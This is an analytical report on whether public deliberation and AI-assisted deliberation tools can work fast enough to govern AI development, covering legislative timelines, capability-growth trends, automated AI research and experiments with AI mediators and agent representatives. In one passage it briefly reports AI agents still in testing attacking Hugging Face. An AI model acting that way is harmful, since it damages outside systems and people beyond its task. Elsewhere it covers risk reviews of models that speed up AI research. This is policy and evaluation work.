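Ordinary legislation can take longer than any of these cases. The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The member states agreed on their position in December 2022, and the European Parliament adopted its position in June 2023. Negotiators reached a deal that December, and the Act came into force on 1 August 2024, 39 months after the proposal.

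Most of the EU AI Act's duties were scheduled to begin after the Act itself took effect. The bans on certain uses of AI applied from February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models from August 2025. Most of the remaining rules were due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying those for high-risk systems by up to 16 months. The original proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models because it came a year and a half before ChatGPT, so lawmakers had to add them while the bill was in progress.

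A citizens' assembly of average length could have fitted into the 20 months the member states needed to agree on a position, without delaying the Act. But in Ireland, lawmakers waited for the assembly to finish before starting their own work. Taiwan's anti-fraud bill went from the cabinet to its final vote in 64 days, so the length of the legislative stage seems to depend heavily on how much the people in power want the law.

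### Where the time goes

The table compares four of the cases, counting from the parliamentary vote in Ireland, the prime minister's letter in France, the first day of recruitment for the European panel and the experts' meeting in Taiwan. The European and Taiwanese processes must have started earlier, so their totals are too low.

| Case | Before the first meeting | First to last meeting | After the last meeting | Meeting stage as share of total |
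|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland, abortion | 19 weeks | 21 weeks | 87 weeks, to a law | 17% |
| France, climate | 13 weeks | 37 weeks | 61 weeks, to a law | 33% |
| European panel | 17 weeks | 9 weeks | Unknown; 16 weeks to a strategy after the earlier panel | About 22%, if the Commission is as quick again |
| Taiwan, online information | 7 weeks | One afternoon | 19 weeks, to a law | Under 1% |

If learning, discussion, drafting and voting had taken no time, Ireland would have had its law after 24 months instead of 29, and France after 17 instead of 26. Taiwan's process would have been only an afternoon shorter. The average process in the OECD's study would have been about a quarter shorter, not counting uptake.

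Even these savings are optimistic, because most of the meeting stage is time between meetings. The Irish members spent about ten days discussing abortion, roughly 1% of the 29 months. Faster discussion would shorten those ten days but not the weeks between them, when members return to their jobs, read and think, and organisers look for the experts members have asked to hear. Involve's standard requires time for reflection between meetings. DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?* adds that the hard work of deliberating is part of its value, because it gives people practice in listening and reasoning together.

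More time can be saved before and after the meetings than during them. A permanent body already has a mandate, staff and a method of recruitment. The OECD counted 41 permanent arrangements in 2023, up from 22 in 2020. AI tools can shorten some of the preparation, and a legal deadline can make an authority reply sooner.

The White House accord set a 124-day deadline for minimum standards. An average deliberative process would have missed it before its first meeting, because preparation takes 12 weeks and recruitment another eight, a total of 140 days. If the two stages had overlapped and the meetings had been held on consecutive days, the same process would have taken about 90 days. The companies would then have had about a month to use the result, provided that someone had commissioned the process on the day of the signing.

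## The argument that deliberation is too slow

An average deliberative process takes six to seven months. The White House accord was signed 17 days after Amodei called publicly for a slowdown. Comparisons like this lead some people to conclude that the public cannot govern AI at all. Their reasoning runs as follows:

1. The decisions that matter have short windows.
2. Sound deliberation takes longer than those windows.
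3. A judgement that arrives after the window has closed cannot govern the decision.
4. So deliberation cannot govern AI development.

The conclusion follows only if the premises hold for every decision that matters, and they hold for some decisions much better than for others.

### Older versions of the argument

The worry is older than modern AI. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, society could change it easily but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Deliberating earlier does not solve this, because an assembly that meets early enough to influence the technology may not know what to discuss. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that society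 can reverse with little difficulty or expense if they prove mistaken.

Lawyers call a related difficulty the pacing problem. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, argued in 2011 that it has two parts. Legislators write laws for existing technology, so the laws become outdated as the technology changes. Legislatures, agencies and courts have also become slower at revising them. If Marchant is right that these institutions have slowed, the gap between law and technology would widen even if AI developers worked at a constant speed.

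Political theorists have asked how speed affects democracy. In "What Time Is It?" (1997), Sheldon Wolin argued that political time had fallen out of step with the economy and popular culture. Democratic politics takes time because people who differ have to hear one another and negotiate, whereas markets and fashions thrive on quick replacement. William Scheuerman's *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time* (2004) argues that speed favours the executive. Liberal constitutions give legislatures the slow work of making general rules for the future and leave quick reactions to the executive. When events speed up, more decisions look like emergencies, and power moves towards presidents and ministers. The accord fits this account, since the President signed it with six companies without a vote in Congress.

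The German sociologist Hartmut Rosa calls the general condition desynchronisation. When a fast part of society depends on a slow part, either the slow part holds the fast part back or the fast part goes on without it. Rosa thinks technology and markets leave democracies less time for each decision, while democracies need more time because a more diverse population shares fewer assumptions and must argue out more before it can agree.

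In *A New Politics of Time*, the political theorist John Keane questions the belief that democracies are at the mercy of speed, and he describes time as malleable. Many of the dates in AI policy support his view. The technology did not require the accord's standards to be ready by 31 January, and the people who chose that date could have chosen another. Defenders responding to an intruder in a computer network, by contrast, cannot choose how long they have.

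The best-known recent version of this argument comes from Amodei, whose June 2026 essay on AI policy compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello to another tree. Amodei writes that in four years, AI models went from barely being able to program to doing most of the programming at the big AI companies. Congress can take that long to pass a single law. Amodei grants that governments are often slow for good reason, because they have grave powers and should not use them in haste.

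But Amodei calls for binding rules on AI, passed much faster than usual, and ends the essay by remarking that Treebeard and his forest "are waking up", partly because the public is alarmed. In Tolkien's novel, the trees debate for three days before going to war, and they still arrive in time to win. The comparison supports the argument's premises about speed better than its conclusion that deliberation is too slow.

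Advocates of deliberation also accept some of the argument. *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance*, a summary of a speech by Chwalisz, notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. The makers and users of a product like that set its norms by default before public debate catches up. Chwalisz takes this as a reason to involve the public sooner.

### Whether the windows are short

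Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that AI's effects arrive more slowly than new models do. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and AI to transform society, but they think the pace of that transformation will depend less on the models than on people and organisations, which change slowly. In medicine, their example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but a new drug still has to go through clinical trials that take years. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that use lags decades behind innovation in fields where mistakes endanger people.

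If they are right, many decisions about AI allow enough time for any of the deliberative methods in use. A health service deciding whether to rely on an AI diagnosis, or a ministry deciding what tutoring software may do in schools, could wait six months for a citizens' assembly and lose little. But adoption is sometimes fast. Snohomish County had adopted several AI tools before its assembly first met, and it did not have to wait for clinical trials.

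The main reply to Kapoor and colleagues is that developers can make decisions inside laboratories without waiting for others to adopt their models. A developer can finish a model, use it to write code for the next one and start another training run before any hospital has tested the first. Models can also cause harm before customers use them, as when agents still in testing attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

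Work inside the laboratories also seems to be speeding up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's study of Anthropic, which found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The size of the effect is uncertain, with estimates that Anthropic was improving its models at between 1.1 and 2.9 times its earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies.

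Kapoor and colleagues partly answer this argument. They see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, and they report that expert reviewers rejected the research papers AI agents wrote for one of their tests. If progress depends on open-ended research, the laboratories will face bottlenecks too. The philosopher Dan Williams has some sympathy with this scepticism, but he argues in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026) that the best sceptical arguments concern how fast and how far AI will go, not its direction. Slower progress would give the public more time to deliberate, but developers would still be making the same choices in private.

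Some of the largest decisions inside AI laboratories already leave a long time for deliberation. OpenAI's post *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company had met a goal announced a year earlier by building an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, 18 months after the post. That is enough time for two average deliberative processes in succession. OpenAI also states that whether and how to proceed must depend on "informed democratic choices", although its own staff still decide whether to "scale, pause, or deploy" each system.

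The window for deciding whether anyone should build an automated researcher is therefore publicly known and more than a year long, but the windows for the training runs and releases along the way are short and mostly secret. If the public waits to be asked about each run, it will probably miss the chance to weigh in on most of them, and together those runs may settle whether an automated researcher gets built.

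### Whether sound deliberation takes longer

Deliberation is too slow for incidents. No method can gather and inform a cross-section of the public within the two days between OpenAI's alert and its admission, let alone within 30 minutes.

In other cases, whether deliberation is too slow depends largely on what counts as "sound". A 90-day process with about four days of meetings could have reported before the accord's standards were due. Someone who thinks four days is too little to understand frontier AI will call that process unsound, but they should also be uneasy that the companies agreed to the text at a lunch.

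Expert review can be slow as well. METR's team spent 11 weeks on its study of Anthropic, nearly twice as long as the meeting stage of an average deliberative process. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assessed the models that Anthropic had on 15 July and appeared on 5 November, 113 days later. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models had been low. It also thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR's doubling time implied that, by the time the review appeared, the best models could handle tasks about twice as long as in July.

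Slowness counts against public deliberation only where a faster body has an equally good claim to decide. If citizens should be excluded because they would act too late, so should independent evaluators, and Congress even more so. That would leave only the companies' own staff, which few critics of slow politics want. Amodei, for example, asks for mandatory testing by outside parties and for the government to have the power to block or reverse a release.

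*Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, lists the pace of AI among the reasons traditional top-down regulation may suit it poorly. It proposes sharing regulatory power among everyone AI affects. This may be fairer, but adding participants is unlikely to save time.

### Judgements that outlast one decision

The third premise, that a late judgement cannot govern the decision, is true of a single decision. But a judgement that comes too late for one release may still govern later ones for as long as it remains valid. Suppose a public body takes seven months to decide what risks a new model may pose, and its answer holds for three years. A developer that releases a model every two to three months will make between 12 and 18 releases in that time. The judgement can govern all of them if someone has turned it into a rule that staff can apply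 quickly.

The same reasoning shows when slowness becomes a problem. Let *T* be the process time plus uptake, and let *V* be the validity period, counted from the day the result takes effect. A standing body that starts a new process as soon as the last one ends produces a judgement every *T* months, so the share of time in which a current judgement exists is

$$\min\left(1, \frac{V}{T}\right)$$

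Whether deliberation can keep up depends as much on how long its results stay valid (*V*) as on how long they take to produce (*T*). If *T* is 6.5 months and *V* is three years, the public always has a current judgement. If *V* is only two months, the public has one about 31% of the time. The rest of the time, developers make choices under an expired judgement.

For judgements tied to what AI can do, growth in capabilities limits *V*. At the 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues found, the time horizon grows over *t* months by a factor of

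$$G(t) = 2^{t/3.6}$$

The table applies this to processes of different lengths, starting from the 27 hours that the best public models reached in November. Its last column uses the slower trend since 2019, which Williams puts at roughly seven months per doubling.

| Time that passes | Growth at 3.6 months per doubling | A 27-hour horizon becomes | Growth at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
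| Six weeks | 1.3-fold | 35 hours | 1.1-fold |
| Three months | 1.8-fold | 48 hours | 1.3-fold |
| Six and a half months | 3.5-fold | 94 hours | 1.9-fold |
| One year | 10-fold | About 270 hours | 3.3-fold |

The evidence given to members of a six-week process would still be roughly right when they finished. By the end of a process of average length, the models would handle tasks three and a half times as long as those the members had studied.

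The growth rate of AI time horizons is more trustworthy than their estimated lengths in hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzes METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take human experts. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Changing the 3.6-month doubling time by 10% gives growth of between 8-fold and 13-fold a year, which makes little difference to a body planning its timetable.

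A more serious doubt is whether benchmarks reflect real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons inferred from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend would predict. The comparison uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has published less. If the pattern holds there too, judgements about AI in ordinary work will stay valid for longer than the table suggests. Judgements about hacking may not, because it is usually easy to check whether an attack has succeeded.

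### Which judgements last

By the same formula, a threshold set at *k* times the present horizon lasts for 3.6 × log₂ *k* months. If a public body had met in November and asked for stricter rules to apply once models could handle 40-hour tasks, the best models would reach that threshold in about two months, well before an average process had finished. For the threshold to last a year beyond a process of six and a half months, the body would have to set it at about 35 times the horizon it had studied, or roughly 950 hours, and would therefore be making rules for systems that nobody had seen.

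Experts have the same trouble with thresholds. On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who has since joined METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest horizon at the end of the year. The record then was about five hours. By 5 March METR had estimated about 12 hours for a newer model, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the January forecasts "much too conservative". In November METR reported 27 hours, which is close to her January median, but it used harder tasks, so it is hard to tell which of her two judgements was more accurate. An assembly that took evidence from her in January would have needed to hear from her again about seven weeks later.

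Tests also become outdated as models improve. In January, METR noted that its own suite contained relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. Once all models pass a test, a rule that names only that test can no longer be used to distinguish between them.

Naming a capability instead of a test score doesn't help much. In a 2022 tournament that Williams describes, forecasters with proven records gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July 2025. A public body advised by those forecasters could reasonably have treated the medal as a distant warning sign and left the details for later. Fixed lists can also draw attention to the wrong dangers. Amodei writes that requirements that matter very little can take up 95% of a company's compliance work under such a list, while the list omits some of the biggest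 risks. He says Anthropic has seen this happen with its own voluntary policies, which are easier to amend than a law.

Judgements about acceptable risk and about who may decide should last longer. How large a chance of mass casualties people will tolerate in return for faster medical research depends on their values, which a tenfold increase in a model's time horizon does not directly change. If the public concludes that a company should not be the sole judge of its own safety tests, that conclusion applies whether a model's time horizon is 27 hours or 270.

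Real proposals mix the two kinds. The legislation Amodei describes would require outside testing of models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. The outside testing requirement and the government's power to block a release could stay useful for years. The list may omit a fifth danger, and the threshold will let risky models through if developers learn to build them with less computing power. A citizens' assembly asked to review the bill would do better to spend its four days on who should hold the power to block a release than on where to set the threshold.

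Even the more lasting judgements can change. People who would refuse a certain risk today might accept it if AI were about to cure a disease they had, or might refuse a smaller risk after a disaster. Opinions about who should decide could shift if AI systems gave better advice than officials do. Nobody knows how quickly such changes happen, so a validity period of three years is a guess, and a public body would need to check periodically whether its judgement still held.

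Lasting judgements also leave more for others to decide. A judgement such as "keep the risk of catastrophe low" can stay valid for a decade, but somebody has to decide which test results count as low risk, and that person makes many of the decisions the public thought it had made. The evidence is often unclear even to specialists. METR reports that much of what it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine them. Anthropic published its own assessment of its July models in August, and METR's doubts about whether they had crossed the company's threshold became public in November.

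## Tools that make deliberation faster

Faster deliberation could inform more decisions about AI before they are made. Researchers have built several kinds of AI tools that might speed it up. Each works at particular stages, so the time it can save depends on how long those stages take without it.

### AI mediation

The Habermas Machine drafts and revises statements that a human mediator would otherwise write. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* describes experiments in which groups of about five people spent roughly 15 minutes on each question, including five minutes at the start writing down their opinions. The system produced drafts within seconds, while human mediators needed several minutes. If a mediator took five minutes to write the first statement and five to revise it, the system would save the group ten minutes per question.

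To compare the system with people, the researchers recruited 75 groups of six and randomly picked one member of each as mediator. The mediators weren't professionals, but they received training and a bonus whenever their group preferred their statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. Its statements were longer (about 126 words, compared with 105), but participants still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length. This small advantage over amateurs doesn't show how the system would compare with an experienced facilitator. Still, its statements were no worse than the mediators', which may be enough to make it useful for saving time.

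Participants' critiques, the slower, human part of the procedure, improved the results. Participants preferred the revised statement to the original between 64% and 68% of the time. The critiques also increased the weight the system gave to minority opinions, from 29% in the first drafts, which matched the minority's share of the group, to 36% in the revised drafts. Participants' views also converged in groups that went through the procedure, but not in groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions. However, an exploratory analysis found similar convergence when the human mediator's statement won, so the procedure may matter more than the AI.

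The researchers then held a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people who were representative of the British population. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%. The assembly covered nine questions in three weekly one-hour sessions, while an average process spends four days on one subject. It was faster mostly because it skipped the learning stage, so members heard no experts and did no fact-finding. The system doesn't check facts either, so a group that starts out misinformed may get a well-written statement that repeats its mistake.

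Larger groups should gain more. The experiments stopped at five people per group, but *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* proposes a way to include 1,000. The system would first find common ground at each of 100 virtual tables of ten, then among the tables in clusters of ten, and finally among the clusters. This still needs testing. At the experiments' average of 65 words, a person could read a thousand opinions in about four hours, so the paper overstates the difficulty when it calls combining even 20 impossible for a human. Working out what a thousand people could jointly accept would take much longer, and AI could save days on that task, as it did with the summary of Taiwan's 2024 assembly.

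AI speeds up mediation without reducing the effort required of participants, so they gain less than organisers do. *Habermolt* (2026), a paper on AI representatives, points out that people must still read, write and return as the discussion develops.

Other 2026 experiments tested related tools rather than the Habermas Machine itself, with mixed results. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups of three discussed how to allocate money to charities. Their satisfaction averaged 4.5 with or without an AI facilitator, and their sense of being heard averaged 4.5 without one and 4.4 with one. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), groups had to identify the best candidate from information scattered among their members. A facilitator for the whole group brought out the most information, but groups whose members had individual AI help were better at using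 what they knew to choose the right candidate.

AI mediation might lengthen recruitment. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people, especially those sceptical of AI, were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it. The study didn't test real AI output, which might have changed their minds. If they remained reluctant after seeing it, organisers would have to send more invitations, and an assembly on AI would have too few of the people most worried about it.

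Critics also object to the kind of deliberation that the Habermas Machine speeds up. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that it overvalues agreement, keeps participation private and reduces people to supplying and rating opinions. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's related objection that Habermas did not think deliberation should be organised around consensus. The machine's designers reply that a group statement can record a lasting disagreement, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of the discussion. This reply answers the complaint about agreement better than the one about privacy, since the designers accept that people who never meet cannot form relationships or read one another's gestures.

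According to *Letter in Science (2025)*, a summary by the research group MINT, the philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg argued in *Science* in May 2025 that participants may trust the system because they misunderstand its design and think it more objective than it is. If so, their preference for its statements could weaken once they knew how it worked.

### From a question to a draft policy in two weeks

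A collective dialogue is an online session in which hundreds of people answer questions in their own words and vote on one another's answers. Konya, Schirch and colleagues used such dialogues to produce guidelines for how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccine information, and wars and conflicts (*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, 2023). Each set of guidelines took two weeks, cost around $10,000 and involved more than 1,500 people from the United States.

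The process starts with a dialogue among 200 to 300 people, who learn about the issue before giving their views. Nobody can vote on every answer, so a statistical model estimates the missing votes. The software then looks for answers with support across demographic groups by checking each answer's support in the group that likes it least. Two answers about vaccines, for example, each had 55% support overall. One was to give people all the available information and refer them to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but only 46% of people under 34 agreed with it. The method favours the other answer, which was to explain that there was a debate and set out the arguments, because it had at least 51% support in every group by age, religion and sex.

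GPT-4 turns the highest-ranked answers into policy clauses, and the organisers choose among them. Experts revise the draft, a second dialogue collects the public's objections, and a larger sample votes on the final text. Overall support for the three sets of guidelines ranged from 75% to 81%. Support is high partly because the method picks clauses that many people already agree with, and it doesn't show that the guidelines work well.

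Much of the time saved came before the discussion. Konya and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a website whose members have already signed up for paid studies, and balanced the sample to match the census. This avoids weeks of sending invitations and waiting for replies, but it reaches only people who have joined the site. Participants also learned about the issue during an online session rather than over several weekends.

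A two-week deliberation would have fit into the 17 days between Amodei's essay and the signing of the White House accord. But the two weeks start only after someone has chosen the question and which public to consult, and few people knew before the final week that an accord was coming.

The project was part of a 2023 OpenAI programme that funded ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants. Landemore writes in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that the programme "never amounted to anything close to what OpenAI's reach could support". OpenAI alone could decide whether to use any faster methods the teams developed.

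### Choosing statements that represent a group

Sometimes a group has no single view to report, and an honest summary needs several statements. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, use a language model to write these statements and a mathematical rule to make the selection fair. If *n* people are to be represented by *k* statements, the rule assigns each statement to about *n*/*k* of them. A selection is unfair if some set of people *S* could complain as follows:

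$$|S| \ge \frac{n}{k} \quad\text{and}\quad u_i(\alpha) \ge \theta > u_i(\omega(i)) \ \text{ for everyone } i \text{ in } S$$

Here *u* is how well a statement captures a person's view, *ω(i)* is the statement assigned to person *i*, *α* is another possible statement and *θ* is any score. In words, there are enough complainers to deserve a statement of their own, and they would all rate the same statement *α* at *θ* or higher, but each has been assigned a statement they rate below *θ*.

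Suppose six people discuss who should test new AI models, and the summary may contain two statements. Each statement must then stand for three people. They rate three possibilities from 0 to 4:

| Person | A: a government agency | B: independent laboratories | C: the developers themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Ben | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Cal | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Dee | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Eli | 0 | 2 | 4 |
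| Fay | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The procedure first finds the statement with the best third-highest rating. This rating is 4 for A and 3 for B and C, so it picks A and assigns it to Ana, Ben and Cal. It then repeats this for the other three people. Their lowest rating is 0 for A, 2 for B and 3 for C, so it picks C. Statement B has the highest total and would be the natural choice for a single compromise. But if the summary contained B and C, with B assigned to Ana, Ben and Cal, those three could complain that they were given a statement they rate at 3 when they all rate A at 4.

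In practice, the model writes new statements and predicts each person's ratings from what that person has written. Fish and colleagues condensed the views of 100 Americans on abortion into five statements, then matched each person in a new sample of 100 to one of the statements. In the new sample, 84 people said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and one felt less than "well" represented. The original proof of fairness assumes the model's answers are perfect. A follow-up, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), extends the proof to approximately correct answers.

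This method could make it faster to write up results, especially for large groups. It may help less with the next stage, since an official who receives five incompatible statements still has to choose among them.

### Interviewing by AI

An interview can bring out reasons that a poll misses, but each one normally requires a human interviewer. According to Landemore, Anthropic used an AI interviewer in 2025 to question nearly 81,000 users of its model Claude in a single week. The users came from 159 countries and spoke 70 languages. They were asked, among other things, how they used AI and what they hoped to use it for. At eight interviews a day each, 100 human interviewers would have needed about 20 working weeks.

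Anthropic could work this quickly partly because it interviewed people who were already using its product rather than recruiting participants by lottery. This left out people who avoid Claude or have no access to it. The participants also did not hear one another's views. Interviews like these are useful for finding out what an assembly should discuss, but they are closer to consultation than to deliberation.

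### AI moderators in video groups

Software can now run many video discussions at once. In *Understanding what citizens think about Antimicrobial Resistance*, Mendelson, Siu and colleagues (2026) report on deliberative polls about antibiotic-resistant bacteria, held in Brazil, Colombia, India, Indonesia, Nigeria and Tanzania between June and August 2024. They randomly assigned 2,419 people either to deliberate or to a control group that only answered the questionnaires.

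Those who deliberated met by video in groups of eight to ten. Stanford's platform managed the queue of speakers, prompted people who had stayed silent, intervened when someone was rude and moved the group through its agenda. It also helped each group agree on two questions for a panel of experts. Humans moderated the sessions with the experts. The event took about ten hours over two days. Support rose significantly for about three quarters of the 45 proposals.

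With around 200 people deliberating in each country, human moderation would have required 20 to 25 moderators at a time. The platform saved the organisers from finding and training them, but it did not shorten the 75-minute discussions. Recruitment also remained slow. In Nigeria and Tanzania, the polling company contacted people in person and by phone to get a high turnout, knowing that this would take longer.

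The polls still finished before the UN's high-level meeting on the subject in September, while governments were negotiating the meeting's declaration. Stanford's lab had already run deliberative polls in all six countries, and the meeting had a public date to plan around, which decisions about frontier AI rarely have.

Some advocates of deliberation want less automation. In *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) object to AI moderators that decide who speaks and enforce rigid time limits regardless of people's emotions or how they communicate. They prefer tools that transcribe the discussion so a human facilitator can pay attention to the group, or that privately coach a beginner. Such tools build people's skills, but organisers would still have to find facilitators.

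### Landemore's three tiers

In August 2026 Landemore proposed combining fast and slow methods. She would prefer a global process held in person over several years, but doubts there is time for it. Her plan therefore has three tiers, each of which can correct the one before:

| Tier | What happens | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| AI-run consultation | Chatbots ask people worldwide what they want from AI and what it should never do, and models draft an interim statement | A draft within months |
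| Live online deliberation | People discuss the draft with one another, with AI facilitators, and test or replace its recommendations | Slower than the consultation, with no date given |
| Assemblies and referendums | Local and national assemblies feed into a global one, which can ratify, amend or replace the earlier results | Several years, if time allows |

The consultation would run on the largest AI platforms, because no government has direct contact with so many people. ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026. For the online deliberation, Landemore cites a 2022 forum that Meta held with Stanford and others, where nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries discussed bullying in virtual reality.

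The plan's main strength is that it doesn't depend on a forecast of AI progress. If AI advances as fast as its developers expect, the public will at least have an interim statement, and if progress is slower, people can replace that statement with something better. Landemore accepts that a consultation of chatbot users would have limited legitimacy, and that AI models can narrow the range of human moral views. She suggests reporting results by region so that disagreements remain visible, and having several models debate the draft to create a record of the positions they abandon.

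She also compares the interim statement to early constitutions, which men wrote without women and later generations corrected. But such corrections can be slow. The US constitution took effect in 1789, and American women didn't win the right to vote nationwide until 1920. An interim statement on AI could become similarly hard to change if companies trained models on it and governments cited it for years before an assembly met. A fixed expiry date would reduce this danger, but it would also leave the public with nothing if the later tiers were delayed.

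The timetable also shows that asking questions is a small part of the work. Anthropic's interviews took a week, but Landemore allows months for the consultation. Rival companies would first have to agree to hold it, choose the questions and decide who drafts the result. Landemore says the first step is to get those in power to commit, and no AI tool makes that quicker.

### Which parts should stay slow

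Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, favour using AI in deliberation but would limit what it speeds up. They call deliberation "inherently slow" because people need time to understand other views and revise their own. Rushing this would lose the change in preferences that makes deliberation valuable. AI should therefore make information easier to reach and leave the thinking to people. By this standard, AI could translate a briefing or simplify its language, but should not cut short the discussion of it.

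Some of the recommended tools would take more of participants' time. In one experiment by Enríquez, an AI asked people to explain the arguments for their own positions but gave them no new information. Extreme positions softened, apparently because people had considered other perspectives and not because their arguments had improved. Adding this exercise to an assembly would lengthen the discussion but might improve it.

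Enríquez and colleagues also distinguish between AI that discovers agreement in what people have written, which is acceptable, and AI that generates a consensus for them, which risks replacing deliberation. The ranking method of Konya and colleagues discovers agreement. The Habermas Machine seems to generate it, although Enríquez and colleagues also cite it as a tool that can identify areas of agreement. The line is hard to draw in practice, because GPT-4 wrote the policy clauses in Konya and colleagues' process, while participants criticised the Habermas Machine's drafts and voted on them.

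One paper's model of online deliberation has four stages: collecting views, reflecting, exchanging arguments and summarising. It starts after the participants have arrived and ends before anyone acts on the result. According to the paper, the evidence it reviews shows that parts of AI-assisted deliberation can work in carefully designed settings, but not that they already work reliably.

### Time saved at each stage

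The common claim that these tools shorten discussion and synthesis but not the mandate, recruitment or uptake is right about the mandate and uptake. On uptake, Weinberg suggests using AI to compare recommendations with later decisions and publish a record of what officials did with them. That would make delay easier to see, which might embarrass an authority into replying sooner, but it wouldn't oblige the authority to do so.

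The claim is less accurate for the other stages. Discussion takes nearly as long as before unless organisers also cut the learning or the time between meetings. Recruitment can become much faster, but only if organisers stop selecting participants by lottery.

| Stage | Usual time | Time the tools save | Condition or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | No reliable average | None | Someone in authority must still agree |
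| Preparation | 12 weeks or more in about half of processes | Possibly weeks, though the studies don't time it separately | Public bodies may need time to buy and check the tools |
| Recruitment by lottery | 3 to 8 weeks | Little or none; text messages help where a government can send them | People must still reply and agree to attend |
| Recruitment from a panel or an app's users | Not comparable | Most of the 3 to 8 weeks | Excludes everyone who hasn't joined |
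| Discussion | 3.7 days over 6.6 weeks | Minutes per question | Larger savings come from less learning or reflection |
| Synthesis | Days, for a large group | Nearly all of it | Someone should check the summary against what people said |
| Uptake | From 47 days to a cabinet decision in Taiwan to 20 months to a law in Ireland | None shown | Depends on the authority |

When preparation and recruitment overlap, the total time saved is less than the sum of these savings. Suppose AI halves the 12 weeks of preparation and the organisers hold all the meetings in one week. The process before uptake then takes nine weeks instead of about 19. Recruitment takes eight of those nine weeks, so preparing even faster would save no more time. About six of the ten weeks saved come from holding the meetings in one week, which organisers could do without AI.

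## Simulated publics and what speed can cost

AI tools save little time on recruiting participants by lottery or on discussion, because people still have to turn up, listen and think. If models stood in for the people, both stages could take minutes. Researchers have built systems that partly or fully replace participants with models.

### Agents that speak for people

Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, test AI agents that each represent one person in a policy discussion. Most of the team works at Google DeepMind, whose parent company sells the kind of model such agents run on. The process has three steps:

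1. An agent interviews the person about the topic before the discussion starts, so that the group's first speaker cannot sway the answers.
2. The agents discuss the policy in writing, under aliases. Each sends one message per round.
3. Another model, the Policy Writer, drafts the policy after each round, and the agents respond to the draft in the next.

In the first experiments, a language model took the place of human participants. It wrote life stories for characters who matched the US population, then played those characters in the interviews. In 1,000 discussions, the characters wrote rules for swarms of AI agents, and 916 of the resulting policies required a human to approve some kinds of action. The characters were so easy to please that every discussion ended at the earliest possible round. The rule a character most wanted appeared in its own group's policy in 90% of cases, but in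 69% it also appeared in the policy of a group the character hadn't joined. The characters probably differed less from one another than real people do.

Anthis and colleagues then forced the agents to disagree by having groups of five divide a budget among four priorities. They measured how close the result came to each character's wishes:

$$S = 100 - \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{4} |p_i - g_i|$$

Here *p* is the percentage a character wants for a priority and *g* is the percentage the group gives it. A character who wants 40, 30, 20 and 10 scores 80 if the group splits the money evenly. Across 5,947 discussions, characters got more of what they wanted if they told their agents to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their preferences in numbers. Speaking later in the round also helped.

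In a repeat with only Google's models, the final budget scored an average of 75.0 for characters with an agent in the group and 68.8 for those without one, a difference of about six points. Every ten extra words per message added 0.36 points, so telling an agent to write 100 words instead of five added about 3.4 points, more than half the benefit of having an agent at all.

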